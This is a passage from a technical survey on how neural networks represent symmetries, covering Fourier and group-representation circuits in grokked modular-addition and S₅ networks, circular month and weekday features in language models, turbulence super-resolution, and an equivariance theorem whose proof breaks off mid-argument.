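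To add a and b on a 12-hour clock, a network can give each candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/12), where k is the frequency. The correct answer always scores 1. For example, 9 + 5 is 2 on the clock. At frequency 1, the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 score 0.87, close to the correct answer, but at frequency 5 they score −0.87. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives the correct answer 2 and every other answer at most 1, so using several frequencies makes errors less likely.

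Computing these scores requires multiplication, since cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. The nonlinear step can produce these products. For example, a neuron that squares its input turns cos α + cos β into an expression containing 2 cos α cos β.

### A transformer that adds modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this method in a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden neurons. They trained it to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, using 30% of all pairs of numbers. The network soon fitted those pairs, but its accuracy on the others stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

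The trained embeddings used six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers made significant use of only five. The embeddings therefore occupied about 12 of their 128 dimensions, too few to guarantee a linear latent action. Clock scores at the five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variance in the outputs. For 433 of the 512 hidden neurons, a simple single-frequency formula explained more than 85% of the variance.

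Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network depends on this structure. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful noise.

### From frequencies to irreducible representations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use the same method for every finite group, with irreducible representations in place of frequencies. In their account, the network embeds a and b as matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each candidate c the score

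tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)),

where the trace tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when the matrix is the identity, which is the case when c = ab. For the clock, this formula gives twice the cosine score above.

The main network had one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and was trained on 40% of the pairs of elements in S₅. Two irreducible representations accounted for essentially all the variance in its embeddings. The one-dimensional sign representation records whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. The four-dimensional standard representation moves five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space the same way the group moves the five objects. Seven hidden neurons used the sign representation, 119 used the standard one, and two were inactive.

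Chughtai and colleagues found the same kind of structure for seven groups, in networks with and without attention. But networks learned different irreducible representations in different training runs, even on the same data. In 50 runs on S₅, the sign and standard representations were the most common, and no network learned the six-dimensional one. Networks trained on the same task can therefore learn different latent actions.

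The evidence was weakest for the matrix multiplication. In the standard neurons, terms from ρ(ab) accounted for only 11% of the variance, compared with 77% for terms from ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately. Removing the ρ(ab) terms ruined the network's performance, so the network certainly computes the product, but how ReLU neurons do this remained unexplained.

### The dispute over cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the S₅ experiment and concluded that the networks do not multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign. They described the neurons in terms of cosets. A coset is the set formed by multiplying every member of a subgroup (a smaller group inside the group) by the same element. For example, the reorderings that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup of S₅, and those that move object 1 to place 5 form one of its cosets.

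Two hidden neurons can together test whether the product ab belongs to this coset, meaning that it moves object 1 to place 5. Suppose the first neuron assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places. The left input contributes the number assigned to the place from which a moves an object to place 5. The right input contributes minus the number assigned to the place to which b moves object 1. If these are the same place, the contributions cancel, and ab moves object 1 to place 5. If the sum is positive, the neuron fires, which rules out every answer that moves object 1 to place 5. The second neuron has the signs reversed and covers the negative sums. Tests for all 25 combinations of object and place are enough to identify any reordering.

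Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the corresponding group for six objects. For the vast majority of neurons, each input's contribution was almost perfectly constant within the cosets of some subgroup, which the matrix account does not predict. They argued that the irreducible representations appear in the weights only as a by-product, because functions that are constant on cosets often concentrate on a few of these representations.

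They also altered the trained networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contributions reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both inputs' contributions left it at 100%, as the cancellation requires. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They took this as further evidence that the networks use cosets, because a neuron with the absolute value outputs zero only when the product is in its coset.

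This last result is weaker evidence than it seems. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, made the same replacement in a network that adds modulo 23, and its loss also fell and its accuracy stayed perfect. Because 23 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the identity, so the network has no useful cosets to detect. A more general explanation is that ReLU(x) = ½(x + |x|). The linear half, x, only adds a contribution from a to one from b, and cannot help to combine them.

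### How the two accounts fit together

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both sides described the individual neurons correctly but neither explained how the neurons work together. The coset account does not specify which numbers the neurons assign to the cosets or how the output layer uses those numbers. It also does not explain why each neuron's weights belong to a single irreducible representation, since a function that is constant on cosets can mix several.

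Their solution uses the five points of the standard representation, p₁ to p₅. Choose a direction v in the same four-dimensional space, and number each place by the inner product of its point with v. A neuron that uses these numbers tests for a coset, and its weights lie within the standard representation. The complete circuit has one neuron for each pair (i, j), and gives the candidate c the score

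−Σᵢⱼ pⱼᵀρ(c)pᵢ · ReLU(pⱼᵀρ(a)v − vᵀρ(b)pᵢ).

The expression inside ReLU compares places, as described above. The neuron fires only when the correct answer does not move object i to place j. The factor in front is most negative for the answers that do make this move, so firing lowers their scores the most.

This circuit has the simplest kind of latent action, a permutation of its neurons. If we replace the left input a by ga, neuron (i, j) takes the value that neuron (i, g⁻¹j) had before. Multiplying the right input by h also only reorders the neurons. A permutation action also moves activity between InceptionV1's curve detectors, but here the formula shows exactly where the action comes from. It requires every neuron to use the same direction v and no pair (i, j) to be missing.

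Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by turning it into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. The program builds an ideal network from the explanation and bounds how much the real network's outputs can differ from it. If the explanation is good, the guaranteed minimum should be close to the true accuracy, and computing it should take less time than checking every pair of inputs.

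On 100 networks trained on S₅, the coset program never guaranteed accuracy above 0%. The program based on the combined account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every pair of inputs. For most of the rest, it guaranteed nothing. In many of these failures, v differed between neurons or some pairs were missing, so the networks themselves departed from the ideal circuit.

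A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset account, because the program uses the worst case for everything the account leaves unspecified, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The account also explains why networks in the earlier experiments learned the standard four-dimensional irreducible representation of S₅ much more often than the only other one of that dimension. The standard representation permutes a set of five points, so its circuit needs 25 neurons, whereas the smallest set for the other representation has ten points and requires 100 neurons.

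The combined account is therefore the best supported for S₅, although it explains only about half of the networks. Addition modulo a prime has no useful cosets, so *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes approximate ones. On the 12-hour clock, frequency 3 places hours 0, 4 and 8 at the same point, and these hours form an exact coset. With 113 hours, no two hours share a point, but a neuron can still respond to a group of hours that lie close together on its circle. Several neurons with different frequencies can narrow down the answer, much as the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 together identify an hour on the 12-hour clock.

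### Why each neuron settles on one frequency

Fitting the data does not require any of this structure. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) construct a network that adds every pair correctly without concentrating its weights on particular frequencies. They explain the preference for single frequencies by the margin, which is the smallest amount, over all pairs, by which the correct answer's score exceeds the highest wrong score. Since larger weights increase every score, they compare networks whose weights have the same overall size. With a very weak penalty on weight size, the network with the lowest training loss also has nearly the largest possible margin.

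Their theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer, no constant terms, and neurons that square their input. A neuron with input weights u and v and output weights w contributes

(u_a + v_b)² w_c

to the score of answer c. The training set contains every pair. The size of the weights is the L₂,₃ norm: one takes the ordinary length of each neuron's weight vector, sums the cubes of these lengths, and takes the cube root. The cube matches the way a neuron's output grows, since doubling all its weights multiplies its output by eight.

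Expanding the square gives u_a², v_b² and 2u_av_b. Averaged over all pairs, the terms that depend on only one input cannot favour the correct sum, so only the product u_av_b contributes to the average margin. For addition modulo p, a Fourier transform turns this contribution into

(2 / ((p − 1)p²)) Σ_{k≠0} û(k)v̂(k)ŵ(−k),

where û(k) is the strength and phase of frequency k in u. Each term multiplies three strengths, while the norm limits the sum of their squares. Splitting a neuron's weights equally between two frequencies divides each strength by √2 and each product by about 2.83. The two products together then reach only 71% of what a single frequency would achieve. A neuron therefore contributes most if it uses one frequency, with phases such that those of u and v add up to that of w.

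Morwani and colleagues prove a similar result for groups whose irreducible representations use real matrices, under a further condition that S₅ meets. For these groups, each neuron uses a single irreducible representation. Their proof depends on the size of the weights, unlike the theorem that derives Fourier features from a network's invariance.

The prediction for individual neurons holds up well outside the theorem's assumptions. In ReLU networks with an ordinary L₂ penalty, the strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of a neuron's Fourier power, compared with almost 100% in the networks the theorem describes. The theorem also predicts that the whole network uses every frequency, or every irreducible representation except the trivial one, but Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five of 56 frequencies, and most of the S₅ networks used only two of six representations.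 The S₅ networks may have been too narrow, since they had 128 neurons and the theorem requires at least 1,190 for S₅. The transformer was wide enough, with 512 neurons when addition modulo 113 requires only 448, but its architecture and weight penalty differed from the theorem's.

### Which frequency wins

The margin argument describes the best solution but doesn't show that training reaches it. He, Wang and colleagues studied the training itself, in networks with one hidden layer that learned the full addition table. At first, each neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. If the weights start small enough, the frequencies within a neuron grow almost independently. A frequency grows faster the stronger it already is and the better its input and output phases match, and training also improves the match. Because growth accelerates, a small advantage in the initial weights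 is enough for one frequency to dominate the neuron.

In a network with 512 neurons trained on addition modulo 23, each of the 11 frequencies was dominant in at least one neuron, and the phases within each frequency were spread evenly around the circle. Each neuron gives a noisy score that depends on its phase, but summing the scores of neurons with different phases cancels the noise. The sum still has false peaks at a + a and b + b, half as high as the peak at the correct answer, a + b. The even spread of phases also lets the group act on the neurons approximately by permutation, because adding the same number to both inputs moves activity from each neuron towards others with a shifted phase.

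He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, extend the theory to every finite group. They prove that an idealised form of training on the full multiplication table, from a random start, leads each neuron to a single irreducible representation ρ with probability one. The matrix describing the neuron's weights in that representation also becomes rank one, so the weights have the form xᵀρ(g)y for fixed vectors x and y. The neurons of Wu and colleagues also have this form, but their cosets require one of the vectors to come from a small set that the group permutes. The theorem does not show that training meets this requirement, so it explains the irreducible representations better than it explains the cosets.

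A network is equally likely to learn any frequency only because the inputs favour none. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) replace arbitrary symbols with encodings in which some irreducible representations are stronger than others. They show that a two-layer network with very small initial weights then learns the representations one at a time, in an order that depends on their strength in the encoding. The training method also affects how many frequencies a network needs. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained in the usual way needed 6.7 frequencies on average to recover 95% of their accuracy, compared with 9.3 for networks trained with an alternative learning rule.

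These analyses describe the weights by their frequencies from the start. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this assumes frequencies are important, and tries to derive their importance from the distribution of the training data. The objection affects the explanation more than the result. Any set of weights can be written as a sum of components at different frequencies, but writing them that way does not imply the finding that one frequency dominates.

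Some of the structure appears before the network can generalise. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examines ReLU networks trained on addition with so many wrong labels that their accuracy was 0.40%. Idealised networks built using the phases of the trained networks' weights reached 95.8%. The idealised wave shapes must account for part of the improvement, but the phases were already in the trained networks. The input weights in these experiments resembled square waves, which contain higher frequencies as well as the main one, so "one frequency per neuron" is an approximation for ReLU networks.

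### What carries over to larger networks

The frequencies appear in more than one architecture. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports embeddings concentrated on a few frequencies in a transformer and two networks without attention, each trained on addition modulo 97, though with only one run of each. Marchetti and colleagues also cite several reports of Fourier features in large language models that do arithmetic.

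The method of analysis is harder to transfer. Nanda and colleagues say that decoding their transformer took a lot of manual work, and that their measurements apply only to small networks on this one task. Even a slightly different task can make the structure harder to recognize. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that networks that multiply modulo a prime do not show the same sparse frequencies as those that add, and that their weights lean towards either cosines or sines. This is probably because multiplication of the non-zero numbers is a different group operation, with its own irreducible representations. Each of these either stays the same or changes sign when a number is replaced by its negative, so writing it in terms of the additive frequencies takes only cosines or only sines. An analyst who did not know the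 right group could easily mistake this pattern for a lack of structure.

The specialisation of each neuron in one irreducible representation does not carry over directly to image networks. A neuron that used only one irreducible representation of the left-right flip would respond to a mirrored image with either the same value or its negative. InceptionV1's paired detectors for left-facing and right-facing dogs instead swap their activity when the image is mirrored. In image networks, it is therefore more reasonable to expect a symmetry to permute neurons than to expect each neuron to use a single irreducible representation.

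## Symmetric data statistics and the features they produce

The simplest explanation for learned latent actions is symmetry in the data, and it requires no theorem about deep networks. If a group leaves the data distribution unchanged, it also preserves the data's main directions of variation, or mixes them only with others of equal variance. A layer that keeps or drops directions of equal variance together therefore has features that transform linearly under the group.

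### From a symmetric distribution to a latent action

Suppose the inputs are vectors x with mean zero and the group acts through orthogonal matrices ρ(g). Flips and quarter turns of a square image are of this kind, because they only reorder pixels. The covariance matrix Σ = E[xxᵀ] contains the average product of every pair of input values. Transforming every input by g changes the covariance to

E[ρ(g)xxᵀρ(g)ᵀ] = ρ(g)Σρ(g)ᵀ.

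But the transformed inputs have the same distribution as the originals, so their covariance is still Σ. Therefore ρ(g)Σρ(g)ᵀ = Σ. The transpose of an orthogonal matrix is its inverse, so multiplying both sides on the right by ρ(g) gives

ρ(g)Σ = Σρ(g).

In other words, Σ commutes with every ρ(g). Now take an eigenvector v of Σ, a direction that Σ only rescales: Σv = λv. Then

Σρ(g)v = ρ(g)Σv = λρ(g)v,

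so ρ(g)v is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue λ. The group therefore maps each eigenspace (all the vectors that Σ multiplies by the same λ) to itself.

To turn an eigenspace into features, let the columns of V be perpendicular unit vectors that span it, and let a layer compute z = Vᵀx. When the input is transformed, the features become

Vᵀρ(g)x = Vᵀρ(g)VVᵀx = R(g)z, where R(g) = Vᵀρ(g)V.

The first step replaces x by its projection VVᵀx onto the eigenspace. This is valid because an orthogonal matrix that maps the eigenspace to itself also maps the orthogonal complement to itself, so the part of x that the layer discards stays perpendicular to the eigenspace. The small matrix R(g) is the same for every input, and these matrices multiply in the same way as the group elements, so they form an exact latent action.

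Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalues. A linear autoencoder, which reconstructs its input through a narrow middle layer with no nonlinear step, learns the space spanned by these leading eigenvectors. For both methods, it is enough for the covariance to be symmetric, even if the full distribution is not. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) defines shift-invariant inputs by this weaker condition.

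### A cycle of four positions

Four values a, b, c and d are arranged in a ring. Each has variance 1, neighbours have covariance 0.5, and opposite values have covariance 0.2. The first row of the covariance matrix Σ is (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5), and each later row is the one above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. Such a matrix is called circulant. A shift by one position sends (a, b, c, d) to (d, a, b, c).

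| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Feature | Feature after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.2 | a + b + c + d | a + b + c + d |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.8 | a − c | d − b |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.8 | b − d | a − c |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 | a − b + c − d | −(a − b + c − d) |

The features p = a − c and q = b − d both have eigenvalue 0.8. The shift rotates (p, q) by a quarter turn to (−q, p). The two eigenvectors are a cosine and a sine of the same frequency, sampled at four points. Longer rings have more such pairs, one for each frequency.

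The argument fails if a layer keeps only part of an eigenspace. With room for two features, the best linear autoencoder keeps the sum and one direction from the 0.8 plane, say a − c. The inputs (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) then have the same features, 1 and 0. After the shift, their second features are −1 and 1, so no map, linear or not, can predict the new features from the old ones. A third feature completes the plane and solves the problem.

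A complete plane is not enough to represent the shift after a ReLU. If two neurons compute ReLU(p) and ReLU(q), the shift requires ReLU(−q), but their outputs don't determine it when q is negative, because ReLU(q) is then zero. Four neurons that compute the ReLU of p, q, −p and −q avoid this problem, because the shift only permutes them. The covariance explains why a network would use this plane, but not why its neurons would be evenly spaced within it.

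### Approximate and repeated structure

Cohen and Welling also proved in 2014 that if the data consist of one template transformed by uniformly random group elements, the data's components in different irreducible representations are uncorrelated. They warned that real data do not meet this condition, since photographs show more upright faces than upside-down ones. They expected the uncorrelated directions to resemble the irreducible ones more closely when the data are more symmetric.

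When the symmetry is only approximate, eigenvalues that would be equal under exact symmetry differ. For the names of the months in 17 million words of Wikipedia text, *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) reports eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59 for the pair with one cycle per year, and 0.88 and 0.76 for the pair with two. A layer that keeps both members of a pair can still have a nearly linear latent action. This depends most on the gap between the eigenvalues the layer keeps and those it discards, because a small asymmetry can mix directions whose eigenvalues are close.

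Symmetry also does not fully determine the features if the same irreducible representation occurs more than once. *Group Symmetry and Covariance Regularization* (2011) shows that an invariant covariance matrix splits into blocks in coordinates suited to the group. In a colour image, for instance, each spatial frequency occurs in the red, green and blue channels. Shift symmetry separates the frequencies, but the data determine how the three colours combine within each frequency.

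Natural images are an approximate case, because the covariance of two pixels depends mostly on their separation. The principal components of image patches therefore look like waves. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) illustrates this with 400,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, but notes that the relation is exact only in the limit of large patches. The left and right edges of a patch are not neighbours, so its covariance matrix is not quite circulant. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) reports that the approximation also holds for real image datasets.

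### Kernels and nonlinear networks

The argument also covers some nonlinear features. A kernel k(x, y) scores the similarity of two inputs, and the counterpart of Σ is the operator

(Kf)(x) = E_y[k(x, y)f(y)],

which turns one function of the input into another. *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data* (2024) sets out two conditions for a symmetry of this operator: the data distribution must be symmetric, and k(gx, gy) must equal k(x, y). Replacing y by gy in the average then shows that K commutes with the group. If φ lists independent functions that span one eigenspace of K, it follows as before that φ(gx) = A_gφ(x) for a fixed matrix A_g.

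For data spread evenly over a circle, one such pair is x₁² − x₂² and 2x₁x₂. Rotating the input by an angle α rotates the pair by 2α. On higher-dimensional spheres, the corresponding functions are spherical harmonics, as *Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers* (2024) notes.

This matters for neural networks because training an infinitely wide network can amount to regression with a fixed kernel that depends on the architecture. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) applies the symmetry argument to fully connected networks, whose kernels do not change when the same orthogonal matrix multiplies both inputs. For these networks, whether the argument holds depends only on the symmetry of the data.

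Networks of ordinary width do not have a fixed kernel. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024) cites evidence that their kernels change rapidly in the first few passes through the data. The eigenfunctions describe which functions a network learns easily, but a hidden layer need not compute complete eigenspaces.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show that a nonlinear step can change how an autoencoder arranges its inputs. They generated 12 input values with a cyclic covariance and trained autoencoders on them with and without a ReLU at the output. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder arranged the inputs in the same circle as the linear one. With six to ten, it placed them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the ReLU removed the resulting interference. With 12, each input had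 its own direction.

When each input has its own axis, the features no longer form a circle, but they are still symmetric because a cyclic shift permutes the axes. However, as with the embeddings of group elements, linear independence alone guarantees a linear map that performs the shift, so only the compressed circle is evidence that the data's symmetry shaped the features.

### Circles from word co-occurrence

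Word embedding algorithms such as word2vec assign each word a vector based on which words appear near it. Karkada and colleagues use an earlier result that these vectors approximately come from the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / [½(P_ij + P_iP_j)],

where P_i is the frequency of word i and P_ij is the frequency with which i and j occur close together. An entry is positive if two words occur together more often than chance would predict. The algorithm multiplies each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue's size, and a word's vector consists of its entries in the results.

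If the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, the 12 × 12 block for the months is circulant, as in the four-position example. Provided the embedding has enough dimensions to reproduce the whole matrix, the principal components of the month vectors are then cosines and sines of the time of year. Co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the interval, so the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. The first two components therefore place the months on a circle, and the later ones bend it into a saddle.

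Karkada and colleagues tested this on embeddings trained on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia, and on the hidden features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Both had the predicted circle. The theory correctly predicted the relative sizes of the components but usually not their absolute scale, partly because it assumes M has no negative eigenvalues, while the real matrix has many.

The same theory applies to historical years, although a finite list of years has ends, so its shifts do not form a group. The theory predicts an open, rippled curve instead of a circle, and Karkada and colleagues found one. The curve has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that those years are not interchangeable with others.

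They also set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance, which erased the circulant block, and computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out "May" when finding the circle, because its other meaning distorts its position.) The information about their order came from other words, such as "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

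Their explanation is that the time of year affects many words at once. The seasonal eigenvalues grow with the number of such words, while erasing the months' block changes only 144 entries of the matrix, so the circle is robust. But moving every month forward by one while leaving "ski" in place would change the statistics, so the symmetry group has to shift all seasonal words together. English has no exact shift of this kind, which would require an idealised vocabulary whose words are spread evenly through the year.

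Prieto and colleagues obtained a similar circle of months with a nonlinear network. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of a set from Wikipedia, and trained a ReLU autoencoder to compress these lists into 1,000 dimensions. As they widened the hidden layer, the months moved towards separate perpendicular directions, and the circle disappeared. Weight decay favours compressed arrangements because they require smaller weights. This explanation does not apply to the circles in networks trained on modular addition, because the inputs there are uncorrelated.

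### What language models do with the circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) had already found such circles in full language models. They grouped similar directions in sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In some of the groups, weekdays or months lay around a circle in calendar order.

They then asked models questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, even though it has the circles. A model can evidently learn the circle without being able to do calendar arithmetic, as we would expect if the circle comes from word statistics.

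To test whether Mistral and Llama use the circle, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the features of the day or month to a point on a circle. They moved this point to the position of a different day or month and replaced the rest of the layer's features with their average. In early layers, this shifted the model's answer almost as much as replacing all the layer's features with those from a question about the other day or month. The circle therefore encodes the starting day or month in a form later layers use.

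*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by converting them to ordinary addition, so the evidence above does not show that models add by rotating the circle. For six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Copying the relevant features from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February. Copying features from month questions into an addition prompt made the model complete it with the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases.

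The copied features also distinguished sums of 9 and 21, although both correspond to September and would be the same point on a 12-month circle. The model combined the two numbers at layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. So a language model can have features with a simple latent action and solve a symmetric task without using that action.

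*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) examined whether positions between the weekdays on the ring mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues found that clock times moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, and that phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much. Moving the features halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

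These results are evidence against a continuous rotation symmetry, but not against symmetry under the cyclic group of seven shifts, which only requires that a one-day shift move each weekday to the next. Neighbouring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart, compared with 51.4 degrees for perfect symmetry.

Context is a more serious complication for a fixed matrix. Gupta and colleagues took about 50,000 web excerpts ending in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. The preceding text mostly moved the positions of all seven variants together. A weekday's position typically varied by 0.65 times the radius of the ring, which fell to 0.23 times after they subtracted the average position of each excerpt's seven variants. Advancing the day by one is therefore close to a fixed rotation around a centre that depends on the context. A matrix that only rotates the plane would wrongly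 rotate the context's contribution too.

### Rotations in turbulent flow

With turbulence, researchers can vary the symmetry of the data while keeping the task the same. The equations of fluid motion have no preferred direction, but a wall makes the flow near it depend more strongly on direction. In *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks*, convolutional networks reconstructed a velocity field at four times the resolution of their input. Their training data came from either the middle of a simulated channel or near a wall. The tests used the 24 rotations of a cube, which map the simulation grid exactly onto itself.

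Additional training samples reduced the equivariance error more for mid-channel data. The table lists the errors, multiplied by 1,000, of networks trained on 1,500 samples each. The networks in the first two rows were trained without augmentation.

| Training data | Error on mid-channel flow | Error on near-wall flow |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-channel | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| Near-wall | 8.5 | 17 |
| Mid-channel, with random rotations | 2.0 | 4.6 |
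| Near-wall, with random rotations | 2.8 | 5.5 |

The network trained on mid-channel flow had less than half the equivariance error of the network trained on near-wall flow when both were tested on each kind of flow. Testing both networks on the same flow matters because near-wall flow is harder to reconstruct. On near-wall flow, the mid-channel network was slightly less accurate (a mean error of 0.0061 against 0.0057), so its lower equivariance error was not just a result of better predictions. This is good evidence that the more symmetric data produced a more equivariant network. Random rotations reduced the equivariance error most for the near-wall training data, which contain the fewest orientations to begin with.

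An earlier study, *Implicit Augmentation from Distributional Symmetry in Turbulence Super-Resolution* (2025), suggests that the variety of samples matters as well as their number. For mid-channel flow, training on three separate regions at a single moment gave about the same equivariance error as training on 100 successive snapshots. Successive snapshots are probably so similar that they add few new orientations.

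Both studies measured only the equivariance of the output, so they did not test whether the hidden layers had a linear latent action.

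## The theorem that identifiable equivariant networks have equivariant layers

Symmetric data explain equivariant features as long as each layer keeps or drops whole eigenspaces, but a deep nonlinear network need not do this. Shahverdi and colleagues instead start from a network whose output is equivariant and work out what this implies for its weights, without using the data. Their result requires the network to be identifiable, meaning that any two parameter settings that compute the same function differ only by known symmetries, such as reordering neurons.

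### The argument in the two-neuron network

The network for |x| illustrates the whole argument. It computes f(x) = W₂ReLU(W₁x), where W₁ is the column (1, −1)ᵀ and W₂ is the row (1, 1). If we replace W₁ with −W₁, the new network computes f(−x), which equals f(x), so (W₁, W₂) and (−W₁, W₂) are two parameter settings for the same function.

How different can two such settings be? Any two-neuron ReLU network for |x| needs one neuron that is active for positive inputs and one that is active for negative inputs. The slopes on the two sides also fix the product of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. All that remains free is the order of the neurons and a positive rescaling of each. Some combination of the two must therefore turn W₁ into −W₁, and here it is the swap P:

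−W₁ = PW₁ and W₂P⁻¹ = W₂.

The first equation means that W₁(−x) = P(W₁x), so negating the input swaps the two neurons. We found the latent action by comparing two sets of weights, without looking at any features. For the rescaled version of the network, with weights (2, −1)ᵀ and (½, 1), the same comparison gives the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (½, 0), as before.

### What the theorem assumes

In general, a network with L layers computes

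f(x; θ) = f_L(… f₂(f₁(x; θ₁); θ₂) …; θ_L),

where θᵢ contains the parameters of layer i. A group G acts on the inputs and outputs. Each hidden layer i also has a group Kᵢ of known symmetries, which are transformations of its features that the next layer's weights can undo. The theorem has three assumptions.

The first is end-to-end equivariance: f(g·x; θ) = g·f(x; θ) for every g in the group and every input x, including images of pure noise. The equality must hold exactly.

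The second is a form of identifiability. A parameter setting θ is identifiable if, for every θ′ that computes the same function, there is exactly one sequence of hidden symmetries k₁, …, k_{L−1} such that

fᵢ(x; θ′ᵢ) = kᵢ·fᵢ(kᵢ₋₁⁻¹·x; θᵢ)

in every layer, with k₀ and k_L equal to the identity. Each layer of the second network thus undoes the previous layer's transformation, does what the original layer did, and applies a transformation of its own. The theorem needs only weak identifiability, which makes allowance for neurons that the network does not use.

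The third assumption is the adjunction property, which means that the first and last layers can absorb the group action into their weights:

f₁(g·x; θ₁) = f₁(x; g⁻¹·θ₁) and g·f_L(x; θ_L) = f_L(x; g·θ_L).

In a fully connected network, this holds whenever the group acts on inputs and outputs by matrices. Transforming the input by ρ₀(g) and then multiplying by W₁ is the same as multiplying the original input by W₁ρ₀(g), which is another weight matrix. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ρ_L(g) transforms the output.

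A convolutional layer cannot absorb an arbitrary matrix, because its weights have to form small filters. Shahverdi and colleagues therefore also prove the theorem under a weaker condition, in which the group acts on the features of every layer from the start and

g⁻¹·fᵢ(g·x; θᵢ) = fᵢ(x; g⁻¹·θᵢ).

For a left-right flip, the condition is that convolving the mirrored image gives the same result as convolving the original image with mirrored filters and then mirroring the output. The theorem then gives the kernel constraint τ(ψ) = P₁ψP₀ᵀ, which holds up to positive rescaling in a ReLU network. ResNet50's downsampling layers violate the condition when the image width is even. Deep Sets, an architecture for unordered collections, can also violate it because its layers can absorb only certain transformations.

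Under these assumptions, every hidden layer has a latent action ρᵢ, which assigns a member of Kᵢ to each g so that ρᵢ(gh) = ρᵢ(g)ρᵢ(h), and every layer is equivariant:

fᵢ(ρᵢ₋₁(g)·x; θᵢ) = ρᵢ(g)·fᵢ(x; θᵢ).

Here ρ₀ and ρ_L are the given actions on the input and the output.

### The proof

Let θ be identifiable and let g be a group element. Suppose we replace θ₁ by g⁻¹·θ₁ and θ_L by g⁻¹·θ_L, and leave the other layers alone. By the adjunction property, the new network computes g⁻¹·f(g·x; θ). It transforms the input by g, runs the original network, and transforms the output back.

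Since f is equivariant, this is the same as f(x; θ), so the changed weights compute the same function. In the |x| network, W₁ changed to −W₁, and the output weights stayed the same because the group does nothing to the output.

Identifiability now supplies a sequence of hidden symmetries kᵢ(g) that relates the two parameter settings. The middle layers have the same weights in both, so for them the relation becomes

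kᵢ(g)·fᵢ(x; θᵢ) = fᵢ(kᵢ₋₁(g)·x; θᵢ).

The adjunction property turns the relation into k₁(g)·f₁(x; θ₁) = f₁(g·x; θ₁) in the first layer and g·f_L(x; θ_L) = f_L(k_{L−1}(g)·x; θ_L) in the last layer. Every layer is therefore equivariant for this one g.

It remains to show that the hidden symmetries for different group elements combine correctly. Applying the relation first for h and then for g gives

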